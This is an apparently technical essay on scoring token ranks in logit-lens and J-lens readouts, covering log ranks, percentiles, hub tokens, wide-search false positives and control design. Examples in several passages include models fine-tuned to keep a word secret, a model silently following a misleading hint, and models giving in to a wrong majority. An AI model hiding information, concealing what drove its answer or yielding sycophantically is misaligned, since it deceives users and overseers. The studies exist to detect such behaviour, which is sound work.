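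Log rank is a reasonable choice when the target's position varies widely. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) use it in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* to study activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. They fine-tuned models to keep a word secret, trained oracles on those models, and compared the secret word's rank inside each oracle with its rank inside an ordinary oracle. In one setting with the secret word "leaf", the median logit-lens rank was 3 in the ordinary oracle and 8,788 in the oracle trained on the "leaf" model. The base-10 logarithm of the ratio between those ranks is about 3.5, whereas a drop of the same number of places from rank 51,215 to rank 60,000 has a log ratio of only 0.07.

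### Why a percentile near 1 can mean little

Percentiles are popular because vocabularies differ in size, and a percentile puts any rank on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table converts some ranks to percentiles for Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens.

| Rank | Reciprocal rank | Log rank | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.0000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
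| 100 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.9996 |
| 1,156 | 0.0009 | 3.06 | 0.9953 |
| 24,833 | 0.00004 | 4.40 | 0.9000 |

At a percentile of 0.9, more than 24,000 tokens still rank above the target. Most of the vocabulary is implausible in a given context, including pieces of code and fragments of unrelated words. A target can reach a high percentile just by ranking above these tokens, which doesn't show that the model represents it.

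The row for rank 1,156 comes from a real readout. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in various languages, each followed by one of several instructions. Some instructions required the model to identify the language, for example by asking which symbol stood for it in a table. A control instruction asked only whether the passage contained a question mark. For a Korean passage with the control instruction, the J-lens at layer 45 gave "Korean" a percentile of 0.9953, although 1,155 tokens scored higher. The top three were "sentences", "sentence" and the Chinese word for "sentence". When the instruction asked for the language's name, the percentile was 1.0000 at both rank 6 and rank 2, so it did not show the improvement.

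For this reason Mazaheri reports differences between conditions, never the percentile itself. But the compression affects differences too. In one experiment, Mazaheri copied a hidden state from a passage in one language into the run for a passage in another, and measured how far the copied language's name rose in the readout three to five layers later. Measured by log rank, the effect of copying at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at layer 33 or earlier, depending on how the passages were paired. Measured by percentile, it was only 1.1 to 2.7 times the largest earlier effect, and the uncertainty intervals all included a ratio of 1. The effect also peaked at different layers, 39 by log rank and 48 by percentile.

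A percentile gives every rank position the same weight. A move from rank 30,000 to rank 5,000 adds 0.10 to the percentile, while a move from rank 500 to rank 5 adds only 0.002. On a base-10 log scale, the first move counts as 0.78 and the second as 2.0. A study of whether a concept reaches the top of the readout should use the log scale, because a percentile would mostly measure reshuffling among tokens that were never near the top.

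Mazaheri also used a third score, the target's log-probability minus that of control tokens of similar frequency. This is again a logit difference, because the softmax denominator cancels. In one comparison, the prompts asked the model to look up a language supplied in the prompt, so it didn't need to identify the passage's language. Compared with the control instruction, these prompts raised the percentile of the passage's language by 0.039 but lowered its margin over the control tokens by 1.26. This can happen if the target overtakes many unrelated tokens but the control tokens' logits rise more than the target's. Someone who measured only the percentile would have reported that the lookup task brings out the passage's language.

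### Counting, ties and word forms

Even a plain rank depends on conventions that papers don't always state, such as whether the top token has rank 0 or rank 1. Mazaheri counts from 1 except in the figure with the Korean example, so the token described there as 1,155th is 1,156th by the paper's usual count. The difference is trivial that far down the ranking, but it matters at the top, where "rank 1" could mean first or second. Reciprocal and log ranks need a count from 1, because 1/0 and log 0 are undefined.

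The next choice is how to rank ties. Bersia and Gaintseva count only tokens with strictly higher logits, so a tie never worsens the target's rank. A stricter rule places the target below every token it ties with, and a neutral one places it in the middle of the tied group. Exact ties are rare in high-precision arithmetic but common in low-precision formats. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so many tokens in a large vocabulary can round to the same logit. Mazaheri stores the model's weights in bfloat16 but does all the readout arithmetic in 32 bits, which largely avoids such ties.

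The lenient rule can also hide a broken lens. If a fault gives every token the same logit, no token scores strictly higher than the target, so the target gets rank 1. It also gets rank 1 if the arithmetic fails and returns "not a number", because every greater-than comparison with that value is false. Computing the rank under both the lenient and the strict rule reveals identical logits, and a separate check catches invalid values.

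The score also depends on which tokens count as the target. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "river" with and without a leading space, and for "River" with a capital. Recent papers handle these variants differently, and they also differ in which other tokens they compare the target against.

| Source | Forms of the target | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Mazaheri | The form with a leading space | The whole vocabulary |
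| Bersia and Gaintseva | The better of the forms with and without a space | The whole vocabulary |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Probabilities added over spaces, capitals and, for Qwen, Chinese equivalents | "Yes" against "no" |
| *The Hard Decision Layer* | One label per answer option | The other answer options |
| *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* | The first token as a clue, then the whole phrase | The vocabulary plus proposed phrases |

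Scoring a word by its most probable form can give a different winner from adding the probabilities of all its forms. Suppose three forms of "river" have a probability of 4% each, and "bank" has a single form with 10%. "Bank" wins if only the best form counts, but "river" wins with 12% if the forms are added. Adding is the better choice if the claim is about the concept and not its spelling, but the investigator then has to add up the forms of "bank" and every other competitor as well, or the comparison will be biased toward the target.

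Different forms of a word can also lower each other's rank. When Mazaheri's Korean passage came with the symbol-lookup instruction, the top of the layer 42 readout was one concept in five forms across two scripts. A form ranked fifth would have had only other forms of the same concept above it.

A scoring rule that works for one model may not work for another. Mazaheri checked the names of 20 languages in several tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. In four models, all 20 names were single tokens, and the forms with and without a leading space were distinct. In Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, only 7 names were single tokens, and the tokenizer dropped the leading space. Scoring the form with a space would have measured something different in that model, so Mazaheri excluded the model.

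### Words that need several tokens

If the target is several tokens long, the usual shortcut is to rank only its first token, which other phrases may share. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives the example of a prompt that describes a black hole without naming it and asks for its boundary, the event horizon. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, which fits both "black hole" and "black coffee". Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" is also ambiguous, because "hole black" would have the same average.

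The paper tested the shortcut on 500 words that are single tokens in all five models studied. Each word has its own J-lens vector, which served as the correct answer. The researchers then split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", and tried to find the word's vector among the 500. The first fragment's vector led to the right word in 29% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. A vector taken from the model's hidden states after it had read both fragments led to the right word in 98% to nearly 100% of cases.

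A first token is still a useful clue to the full phrase. Given the correct first token and the original prompt, the models completed the phrase in 89.9% of cases. But the completion rate doesn't show that the hidden state contained the whole phrase, because the prompt describes the concept and a model could work out much of the phrase from that description alone. An investigator who ranks only first tokens should report "black" at rank 8, not "black hole" at rank 8, and look for other phrases that begin with that token.

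### First of four, 9,000th overall

Some studies rank the target against a few candidates instead of the whole vocabulary. In this invented example, a model with 50,000 tokens answers a multiple-choice question, and a middle layer gives these logits:

| Token | Logit | Rank among the four | Rank in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 9,000 |
| C | 1.1 | 2 | 9,900 |
| A | 0.9 | 3 | 12,000 |
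| D | 0.4 | 4 | 19,000 |

B scores highest of the four options, but it leads C by only 0.1, and 8,999 other tokens score higher than B. Ranking first among the options therefore doesn't mean that the layer is close to producing B.

Ranking first among a handful of candidates is weak evidence if the candidates are arbitrary. A token at rank 9,000 of 50,000 scores higher than 82% of the vocabulary, so it would beat three randomly chosen tokens about 55% of the time (0.82³). Even against 99 random tokens, "Korean" at rank 1,156 of 248,320 would come first about 63% of the time. Controls that resemble the target make a harder test.

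*The Hard Decision Layer* ranks only the answer options, which suits its aim of finding when a model settles on one of them. It tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. In Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, the letter the model finally chose had an average rank of 2.42 at layer 24, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, and 1.01 at layer 25. The paper takes this as evidence that the model commits to an answer at layer 25.

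The jump could partly be a threshold effect like the one in prompt A. If the four letters have almost equal logits before layer 25, small differences determine their order, and a modest shift could settle it. A smooth change would look this abrupt only if the chosen letter took the lead at the same layer in nearly every question. The standard deviation of its rank did fall sharply, from 1.07 to 0.10, so something changes at that layer across questions, but it may not be a large step in the logits. The method already records the four logits, so plotting the chosen letter's average lead by layer would show whether it is.

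Another limitation, noted in the paper, is that it counts only the standard labels and not alternatives such as "b", "second" or "B)". A test with different labels suggests this matters. On the QASC dataset, Qwen's readout from layer 25 onward was correct 70% of the time with letters but 57% with roman numerals, even though its final accuracy was slightly higher with roman numerals (77% against 72%). The choice of label therefore affected the middle-layer readout more than the final answers.

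The number of candidates also changes what a success rate means. In Mazaheri's experiments, the model scored 94% on both the control questions, which have two possible answers, and the symbol-lookup questions, which have four. If the scores are rescaled so that chance is 0% and perfect is 100%, they become 88% and 92%, respectively.

How a study builds its candidate list can matter more than how it scores the candidates. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes phrases and then ranks them alongside the vocabulary. In Qwen3-14B with the J-lens, the correct phrase reached the top ten for 31.5% of prompts. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the list by hand, the figure rose to 98.8%. The scoring rule was the same in both cases, so the second figure shows how well the method ranks the correct phrase once someone has supplied it, not how often it finds the phrase by itself.

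### What to report together

Rank in the full vocabulary and the logit difference from a control token work well together because each shows something the other can miss. "River" can score three logits higher than "desert" when both are below rank 20,000, which only the rank would show. "River" can also fall hundreds of places because unrelated tokens rose, and the difference from "desert" shows whether it also fell relative to a comparable word. A logit difference can grow because the control's logit fell, so the control's rank should be reported too.

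An invented entry might read: "We applied the logit lens with final normalisation at layer 20, last position. 'River' (leading-space form) has rank 14 of 50,257, counted from 1, with no ties. Its logit is 2.1 above that of 'desert' (rank 310) and 1.3 below that of the top token, 'water'." This entry gives the top token as only one part of the result, and a reader can work out hit@k, the reciprocal rank, the log rank and the percentile from it. If the study uses a smaller candidate set, the entry should list the candidates and give the target's rank among them as well as its rank in the full vocabulary. If the target has several tokens, the entry should name the one the investigator ranked.

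## False positives: common tokens, wide searches and the controls for them

Some tokens rank high on almost any input. If "river" has rank 14 on a prompt about a river, it may have a similar rank on a prompt about tax law. An investigator who searches enough layers and positions will also find almost any token near the top somewhere. In either case, the readout appears to support a claim about the prompt, but it would have looked much the same if the claim were false.

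### Why some tokens rank high on any input

A token's logit is the dot product of its row in the unembedding matrix, w_v, with the normalised hidden state, n(x), for an input x. Let m be the average of n(x) over many unrelated inputs. The logit then splits into two parts:

z_v(x) = w_v · m + w_v · (n(x) − m)

Only the second part depends on x. The first part raises the score of any token whose row points in roughly the same direction as m, and it does so in every readout. If the increase is large enough, the token is a hub token, one that scores high for many unrelated inputs.

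Part of m may come from the normalisation step. GPT-2's final normalisation ends by adding a learned constant to each entry of the vector. The unembedding matrix turns these constants into a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, usually called the final bias. This bias is the same at every layer and in every lens that keeps the final normalisation, and in GPT-2 it tends to be higher for common tokens. Many newer models, including Qwen3-8B, use RMSNorm, which adds no constant, but their average hidden state can still favour common tokens.

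Outlier dimensions, a few entries of the hidden state that are much larger or more variable than the rest, also contribute to false positives. Belrose and colleagues found that two of them appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the variation in the hidden states from then on. If such an entry is large and positive on nearly every input, every token with a large positive weight for that entry will score high on nearly every input.

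A longer row makes a token's logit swing further in both directions, rather than giving it a constant advantage. The top of a ranking contains only extreme values, so tokens with long rows appear there more often than their share of the vocabulary would suggest. In an invented example, 50,000 tokens have logits that follow bell curves with the same mean. The standard deviation is 1 for 49,000 of them and 1.5 for the other 1,000, which have longer rows. The long-row tokens are 2% of the vocabulary, but they take about six of the top ten places on average.

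In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. This hubness can be an artefact of how distances behave in such spaces. Nielsen and Macocco (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, prove that this cause doesn't apply to the comparison between hidden states and unembedding rows that produces a model's predictions. They still find a high degree of hubness there, and the hubs are frequent tokens, modulated by the context. They conclude that language models have learned to guess by constantly giving frequent tokens a high probability.

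That is a sensible strategy for predicting text, so these hubs aren't errors in the model. They are a problem only when someone reads the top tokens as a description of the prompt. Context affects which frequent tokens rank high, so subtracting a constant from each token's score won't remove the hubs completely.

The logit lens adds a bias of its own, which Belrose and colleagues measured by comparing its average output with the model's. They argue that, because of this bias, its successive readouts can't be treated as a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in. Anyone who knew which tokens the lens underrates at a given layer could profit on average by betting on them against the lens, which wouldn't be possible if the readouts were rational beliefs. The tuned lens had much less bias. But this bias is measured against the model's output, which itself favours common tokens, so even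 an unbiased lens would rank "the" near the top on many unrelated prompts.

### Subtracting a token's usual score

The simplest correction is to run the same lens on unrelated prompts, at the same layer and at comparable positions, and subtract each token's average logit. This removes the constant part, w_v · m, including the final bias. Dividing the result by the token's standard deviation over those prompts also corrects for long rows. These numbers are invented:

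| Token | Logit on the river prompt | Average on unrelated prompts | Standard deviation | Logit minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 12.0 | 11.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| water | 11.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| London | 10.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| river | 10.0 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

"River" has the lowest raw logit of the four tokens. Subtracting each token's average moves "the" to the bottom but puts "London" first, because its logit varies so much that a gain of 4 is not unusual. Dividing by the standard deviation then puts "river" first. This last step needs a reasonable number of reference prompts, since a token whose standard deviation is underestimated would rank too high.

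The raw ranking shows which token would score highest if the model stopped at this layer, and that calculation should include the final bias because the model uses it. A claim about the prompt needs the corrected ranking, which shows what is unusual about this hidden state. An investigator who compares one token's logit between two prompts doesn't need to subtract anything, because the constant cancels, but it doesn't cancel when the comparison uses ranks.

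### A test on GPT-2

In a 2026 forum post, a self-described beginner tested on GPT-2 whether the J-lens improves on the logit lens. The experiment shows how much common tokens can affect a comparison of lenses. Ranks in the post start at 0.

The main test used 60 prompts held out from fitting the J-lens. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final top token at 11 layers of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. A second test, at layer 9, scored the lenses on the tokens one to five positions later. The J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. If these are differences in log-probability, it gave the right tokens several thousand times less probability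 than the logit lens did.

The author checked the code in two ways. Replacing the J-lens matrix with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed slopes matched the effects of small real changes to the network to within about one part in a million. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text cut the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still did worse everywhere.

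For GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the post reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens at one of 23 layers, but the ranks it lists for that layer are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would be a narrow loss. On later tokens, the J-lens's deficit grew from 5.0 nats one place ahead to 7.3 nats five places ahead. The author considers this a bad sign for the lens, although the deficit was smaller than in the small model at every distance.

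The author then measured the final bias. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, it correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, close to the 0.67 that another forum user had reported. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer therefore came from a constant that favours common tokens, which are often the right answer. The J-lens's new rank is worse than the roughly 25,000 that a random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give on average, so without the bias, its scores at that layer seem to have pushed the right tokens down.

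A J-lens that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each matrix, with the rest set to zero, beat the logit lens on median rank at 7 of 11 layers. This was a false positive, because the lens gave almost the same answer to every prompt and scored well by choosing common tokens. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came first, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Counting the distinct top tokens over a varied set of prompts takes a minute and can reveal this problem.

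The experiment provides narrower evidence against the J-lens than its score suggests. The main test measures how well a lens recovers the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens weakest at that through most of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens also lost on later tokens, a test closer to its purpose, and that loss is harder to discount. Neither test includes an unspoken intermediate concept such as "Mars", where the J-lens did best. GPT-2 is also small, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The 20-fold improvement from leaving out early positions suggests that fitting details matter a good deal in this model.

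### Do English tokens mean that a model thinks in English?

When a model processes a Chinese prompt, its middle-layer readouts often contain English words. Gurnee and colleagues saw this with the J-lens and took it as evidence that the intermediate computation happens in English. This inference is a good test case for the problems above because English tokens are common and the claim is about the words themselves.

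An interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the paper suggested another explanation. The rows for an English word and its translation are probably similar, differing mainly by a component for the language. If English rows are also somewhat longer, because English tokens are more common, then English logits vary more and English words take more of the top places. The hidden state could then contain the concept without favouring either language. The reviewer had not measured the rows, and on balance he still thought the paper's evidence pointed toward English as the default. He suspected that Chinese models use a mixture.

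*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language of the text used to fit a J-lens affects which words come out, by fitting separate lenses on English and Chinese web text and applying them to the same hidden states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London.

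In Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. To check how much of this was ordinary variation, He and colleagues fitted a second lens in each language on a fresh set of 100 texts. Two lenses in the same language differed on only 1% to 10% of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses differed on 51% to 80%. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script over the tested layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This split was less frequent with 300 texts per lens, and it was absent for digits and proper nouns written the same way in both languages.

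So the language of the top token can depend on the investigator's choice of text, which the model has no access to. To test whether the lenses agreed on anything more basic than language, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each vector as a sum of a small number of reusable components, called features. This let them split a token's logit into contributions from each feature and find the largest.

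At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts but the same leading feature on 75%. Where the top tokens differed, the leading feature still matched 44% of the time in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. A match could be uninformative if a few features contributed to everything, so the full pattern of contributions was also compared. The average cosine similarity was about 0.70 between the two lenses on the same prompt and below 0.10 between different concepts from the same type of task, so the agreement is fairly specific to the concept.

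These results support a claim such as "this hidden state contains information about London" better than "the model is thinking in English", though they don't show that the second claim is false. The logit lens isn't fitted on any text, so He and colleagues' result doesn't apply to it, but the reviewer's point about row lengths does. An investigator who wants to defend the second claim could compare translation pairs after dividing each logit by its usual spread, and repeat the reading with lenses fitted on each language; English would have to stay ahead in both tests.

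### How a wide search finds something

Readout tools make it easy to look for a token in many places. The interactive display in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lets the user pin a token and see a heatmap of its rank at every layer and position. With 25 layers and 50 positions, the heatmap gives the user 1,250 chances to find a good rank.

Suppose the lens were pure noise, so that a token's rank was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 50,000. A single look would then put the target in the top ten with probability 10/50,000, or 0.0002. If the looks were independent, the chance of at least one hit in 1,250 would be

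1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1250 ≈ 22%

The best rank in the heatmap would be even less impressive than it looks, because half of all tokens, however irrelevant, would reach rank 28 or better somewhere in it. If the position were fixed beforehand and only its 25 layers were searched, half would reach about rank 1,370 or better, so a rank as good as 28 would be much less likely to arise by chance.

Real readouts violate both assumptions. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so hits tend to come in runs. If every hit lasted for five layers, 1,250 looks would amount to about 250 independent ones, and the chance of finding anything would fall to about 5%. The expected number of hits would still be 0.25, because runs would be rarer but each would contain five hits. A run of good ranks over several layers therefore isn't several pieces of evidence, and may be a single coincidence.

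Hub tokens, by contrast, are more likely to produce false positives. Every readout has exactly ten tokens in its top ten, so the chance of a hit averaged over a 50,000-token vocabulary is always 10/50,000, even if the lens is biased. But the chance for individual tokens can range from almost zero to far above that average. In 1,250 independent looks, an average token has a 22% probability of appearing at least once, while a token ten times likelier to reach the top ten has a 92% probability. A rare word with a short unembedding row would have a probability well below 22%, so a single hit would be much stronger evidence.

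Searching for any of several words creates still more chances for a false positive. With a list of 50 related words, noise alone would produce an average of 12.5 hits in the same heatmap. If the investigator has no list and scans for anything striking, nobody can calculate the chance of a false positive, because nobody knows which words would have counted. Users of a public J-lens demonstration noticed sexual words at the top of Qwen's early-layer readouts, apparently regardless of the topic. Someone who had tried only one prompt might have thought the words revealed something about how the model processed it.

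The same issue affects the pass@k comparisons between lenses, because they search every layer. Each lens gets the same number of layers, but a lens whose readouts change a lot from layer to layer gets more distinct chances to match than one whose readouts barely change. Running the same search for irrelevant words would show how much of each lens's score this explains.

The best way to estimate how often a single finding would occur by chance is to repeat the whole search for, say, 200 control tokens, rather than rely on a formula. If 30 of them reach the top ten somewhere in the heatmap, a hit for "river" would have about a 15% chance of occurring anyway. The dependence between layers is the same for the controls as for the target, so it needs no separate correction. The controls account for the tokens' own biases only if they resemble the target.

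### Choosing the controls

Different controls rule out different explanations, and a study usually needs more than one.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Comparable tokens on the same prompt | Tokens of this kind score well here |
| The same token on unrelated prompts | This token scores well everywhere |
| The same text without the key instruction or fact | The text alone brings up the token |
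| A layer band and position fixed beforehand | The search found a lucky cell |
| A word list fixed beforehand | The investigator chose the words after seeing them |
| A case where the answer is known | The method can't detect the thing at all |

A good control token matches the target in kind, frequency and form. For "Spain", another country name with a leading space is better than a random word, since a prompt about geography will raise all country names to some extent. Even tokens with similar frequency may differ in average rank, so it helps to compare their ranks on unrelated prompts first. Closely related words make bad controls because a real representation of a river, for example, could raise both "river" and "stream" and leave no difference between them.

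*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) combines several of these controls. Sutradhar and Roger trained versions of Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in the prompt as true, then tested whether the models still registered false statements as false. Their score is the number of words from a fixed list that appear in the J-lens's top ten, averaged over layers 16 to 28. The list has 15 English words, such as "false" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones.

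A raw count would be hard to interpret, because a text that discusses an error will contain words for errors. The researchers therefore also measured the score with no statement in the prompt and with a true one. Just after the tag, the original model scored 0.534 for false statements and 0.007 for true ones, while the trained model scored 0.013 and 0.010. The trained model's scores would mean little without the original model's, which show that the list can detect falsity.

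The score could also have been low because the lens was fitted on the original model, and training might have moved the representation to where that lens couldn't detect it. But with a new lens fitted on each trained model, the gap between false and true statements was still at most 0.004. The word list also includes words such as "confused", which can appear for reasons other than falsity. The true-statement baseline controls for this only if true and false statements are equally confusing.

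Another control uses only the prompt's text and ignores the model's hidden states. One forum user tested whether a J-lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question. The user chose a list of telltale words using two wordings of the hint, then tested it on 282 examples with three other wordings. When an example where the model followed the hint was compared with one where it didn't, the lens score was higher for the hint-following example 74.6% of the time. A simple classifier based on the words of the prompts reached 69.0%, and the lens's lead was too small to meet the standard the user had set beforehand. The lens scores did carry information about whether the model followed the hint, but most of that information may have been available from the text.

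### A worked design: *Silent Dissent*

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used most of these controls in one study. They asked whether a language model that gives in to a majority still represents the fact behind its original answer. In a typical example, the model must name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. It first answers alone, correctly. Three scripted participants then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again. The target token is "Spain", which nobody mentions in the conversation. Ni and Zou call it the bridge because the model has to identify the church's country before it can name the capital.

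For each question, Ni and Zou drew a control bridge at random from another question of the same type that the model could also answer. It appears nowhere in the conversation. The score is

score = hit@100(bridge) − hit@100(control bridge)

averaged over a fixed band of layers at the position where the second answer begins. If "Spain" is in the top 100 at six of eight layers and the control "Japan" at one, for example, the score is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. Because each question gets its own random control, a country that is the target in one question can be the control in another, so a general preference for certain country names should largely cancel out over many questions.

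The control also shows how misleading the uniform calculation can be. The top 100 is between 0.04% and 0.08% of these models' vocabularies. In the development data for Qwen3.5-4B, the control bridge was in the top 100 between 2% and 5% of the time, at least 25 times as often as uniform ranks would predict. Some names contain several words and are scored by the best one, but this explains only a small part of the difference. An investigator who compared "Spain" with uniform chance would have mistaken much of this background rate for a discovery.

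Ni and Zou fixed the layers, question types and hypotheses for each model before running its test questions. They chose them on separate questions with different bridges, so that a layer couldn't be chosen just because it happened to suit "Spain". Registration made their later changes to the rules visible. The planned top-10 cutoff selected no layers in the development data, so they switched to the top 100 before any test. For Qwen3.6-27B, the original rule selected only a layer near the output where both lenses did equally well, so they wrote a new rule that favours layers where the J-lens beats the logit lens. Any later J-lens advantage in that model is therefore partly a result of the selection rule. The rule for Gemma-4-E4B didn't use logit-lens results, which makes Gemma the fairer comparison.

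The table gives the results for cases where the model gave in. The last column uses no cutoff and shows, in powers of ten, how far the bridge ranked above the control.

| Model | Cases | J-lens, top 10 | J-lens, top 100 | J-lens, top 500 | Logit lens, top 100 | J-lens rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 168 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
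| Gemma-4-E4B | 120 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 485 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The score depends heavily on the cutoff. With the planned top 10, three of the four models would have shown nothing. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score falls when the cutoff widens from the top 100 to the top 500, so the control must have gained more hits than the bridge. The bridge still outranks the control in all four models without a cutoff, so the direction of the main result doesn't depend on one. However, removing the cutoff eliminates the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reverses it in Gemma. In Gemma, the logit lens also ranks the bridge above the control, but mostly outside the top 100.

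A control bridge can't rule out the possibility that the words of the question bring up "Spain" even if the model never worked out the answer, since "Spain" has an obvious connection to the Sagrada Familia and "Japan" doesn't. But when a coordinator ordered the model to give a particular wrong answer whatever it believed, the bridge's score was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the models answered alone. The name of the church was still in the text, so the name alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

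The models might also have recovered "Spain" from their earlier answer, "Madrid", which stayed in the conversation. When Ni and Zou repeated the test with that answer hidden, the scores were 0.43, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.25, in the order of the table, so the models could get the bridge from the question alone. Llama's score rose from 0.03 to 0.25, so its earlier score was not evidence that it couldn't represent the bridge.

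Ni and Zou also looked for the bridge ("Italy" in this example) behind the majority's wrong answer. The word "Rome" alone might raise the score for "Italy", so in the comparison condition one participant said that it had briefly considered the wrong answer before agreeing with the model. In the two Qwen models and Gemma, the score for the wrong bridge was 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 when the model gave in to the majority, and at most 0.03 in the comparison condition. Even when a participant named the wrong bridge, the score reached only 0.18, 0.06 and 0.01. But in most of the question types, many bridges fit the same answer, so Ni and Zou don't claim that the models inferred the premise behind it.

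Ni and Zou's failed first attempt shows why the controls should include cases where the model's own answer is known. They used multiple-choice questions and looked for the letter of the model's original answer at the point where it gave its new one. The original letter ranked first in only about 6% of the cases where the model gave in to the majority. They also ran cases in which a coordinator told the model which letter to report, so its own answer was known to differ from the one it stated. The readout ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 of these cases, so the low rate in the first test can't show that the majority had really persuaded the model.

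## Summarising ranks from a few prompts

A target's rank can vary widely between prompts, even when the investigator fixes the layer, position and control tokens in advance. "River" might rank 3rd on one prompt about a river and 20,000th on another. To summarise five such prompts in a single figure, the investigator has to choose a type of average, and that choice can decide the result.

### Why rank noise depends on where the token sits

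Suppose again that the logits of a 50,000-token vocabulary follow a bell curve, and let x be the target's logit in standard deviations above the mean. The expected number of tokens that score higher is

50,000 × (1 − Φ(x))

where Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. As the earlier example with this curve showed, a rise of half a standard deviation gains a token thousands of places in the crowded region but very few near the top. The proportional effect runs the other way. From x = 1 to x = 1.5, the number of tokens above the target falls by a factor of 2.4, while from x = 3 to x = 3.5 it falls from 67 to 12, a factor of nearly 6.

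Random variation has the same effect. If the target's logit shifts by a small amount δ between two equivalent prompts, its rank shifts by about 50,000 × φ(x) × δ places, where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x. The table shows the effect of a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

| Target's logit (x) | Tokens expected above it | Shift in places | Shift as a share of those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
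| 0 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 8% |
| 1 | 7,933 | 1,210 | 15% |
| 2 | 1,138 | 270 | 24% |
| 3 | 67 | 22 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 42% |

From the top row to the bottom, the shift in places varies by a factor of about 3,000, but the proportional shift varies by a factor of only five. This is a good reason to compare ranks on a log scale, where equal ratios are equal distances. The logits at ranks 20,000 and 22,000 differ by only about 0.1 standard deviations, while those at ranks 5 and 50 differ by about 0.7.

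The noise in a token's rank is the noise in its logit times the number of tokens per unit of logit around it. This rule holds for any distribution, so it applies even though real logits don't follow an exact bell curve. An investigator can measure the density of tokens by counting those within 0.1 logits of the target. A token at rank 1 stays there through any noise smaller than its lead over the second token, so its rank can be the same in all five readings even if the lead varies a good deal.

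### Four averages of the same five ranks

The ranks in the next table are invented. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five ranks, or equivalently 10 raised to the average of their base-10 logs. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/rank, so higher is better. Each row after the first changes one rank.

| Ranks | Mean | Median | Geometric mean | Mean reciprocal rank |
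|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 40, 20,000 | 4,009 | 3 | 22 | 0.372 |
| 1, 2, 3, 40, 60 | 21 | 3 | 6.8 | 0.375 |
| 2, 3, 3, 40, 20,000 | 4,010 | 3 | 27 | 0.238 |
| 1, 2, 40, 300, 20,000 | 4,069 | 40 | 54 | 0.306 |

The mean depends almost entirely on the worst prompt, which accounts for 99.8% of the total in the first row. That prompt's rank lies in the crowded region, where noise can easily move it by 2,000 places, which moves the mean by 400. Changing that rank from 20,000 to 60 cuts the mean from 4,009 to 21. Changes near the top of the ranking barely affect the mean.

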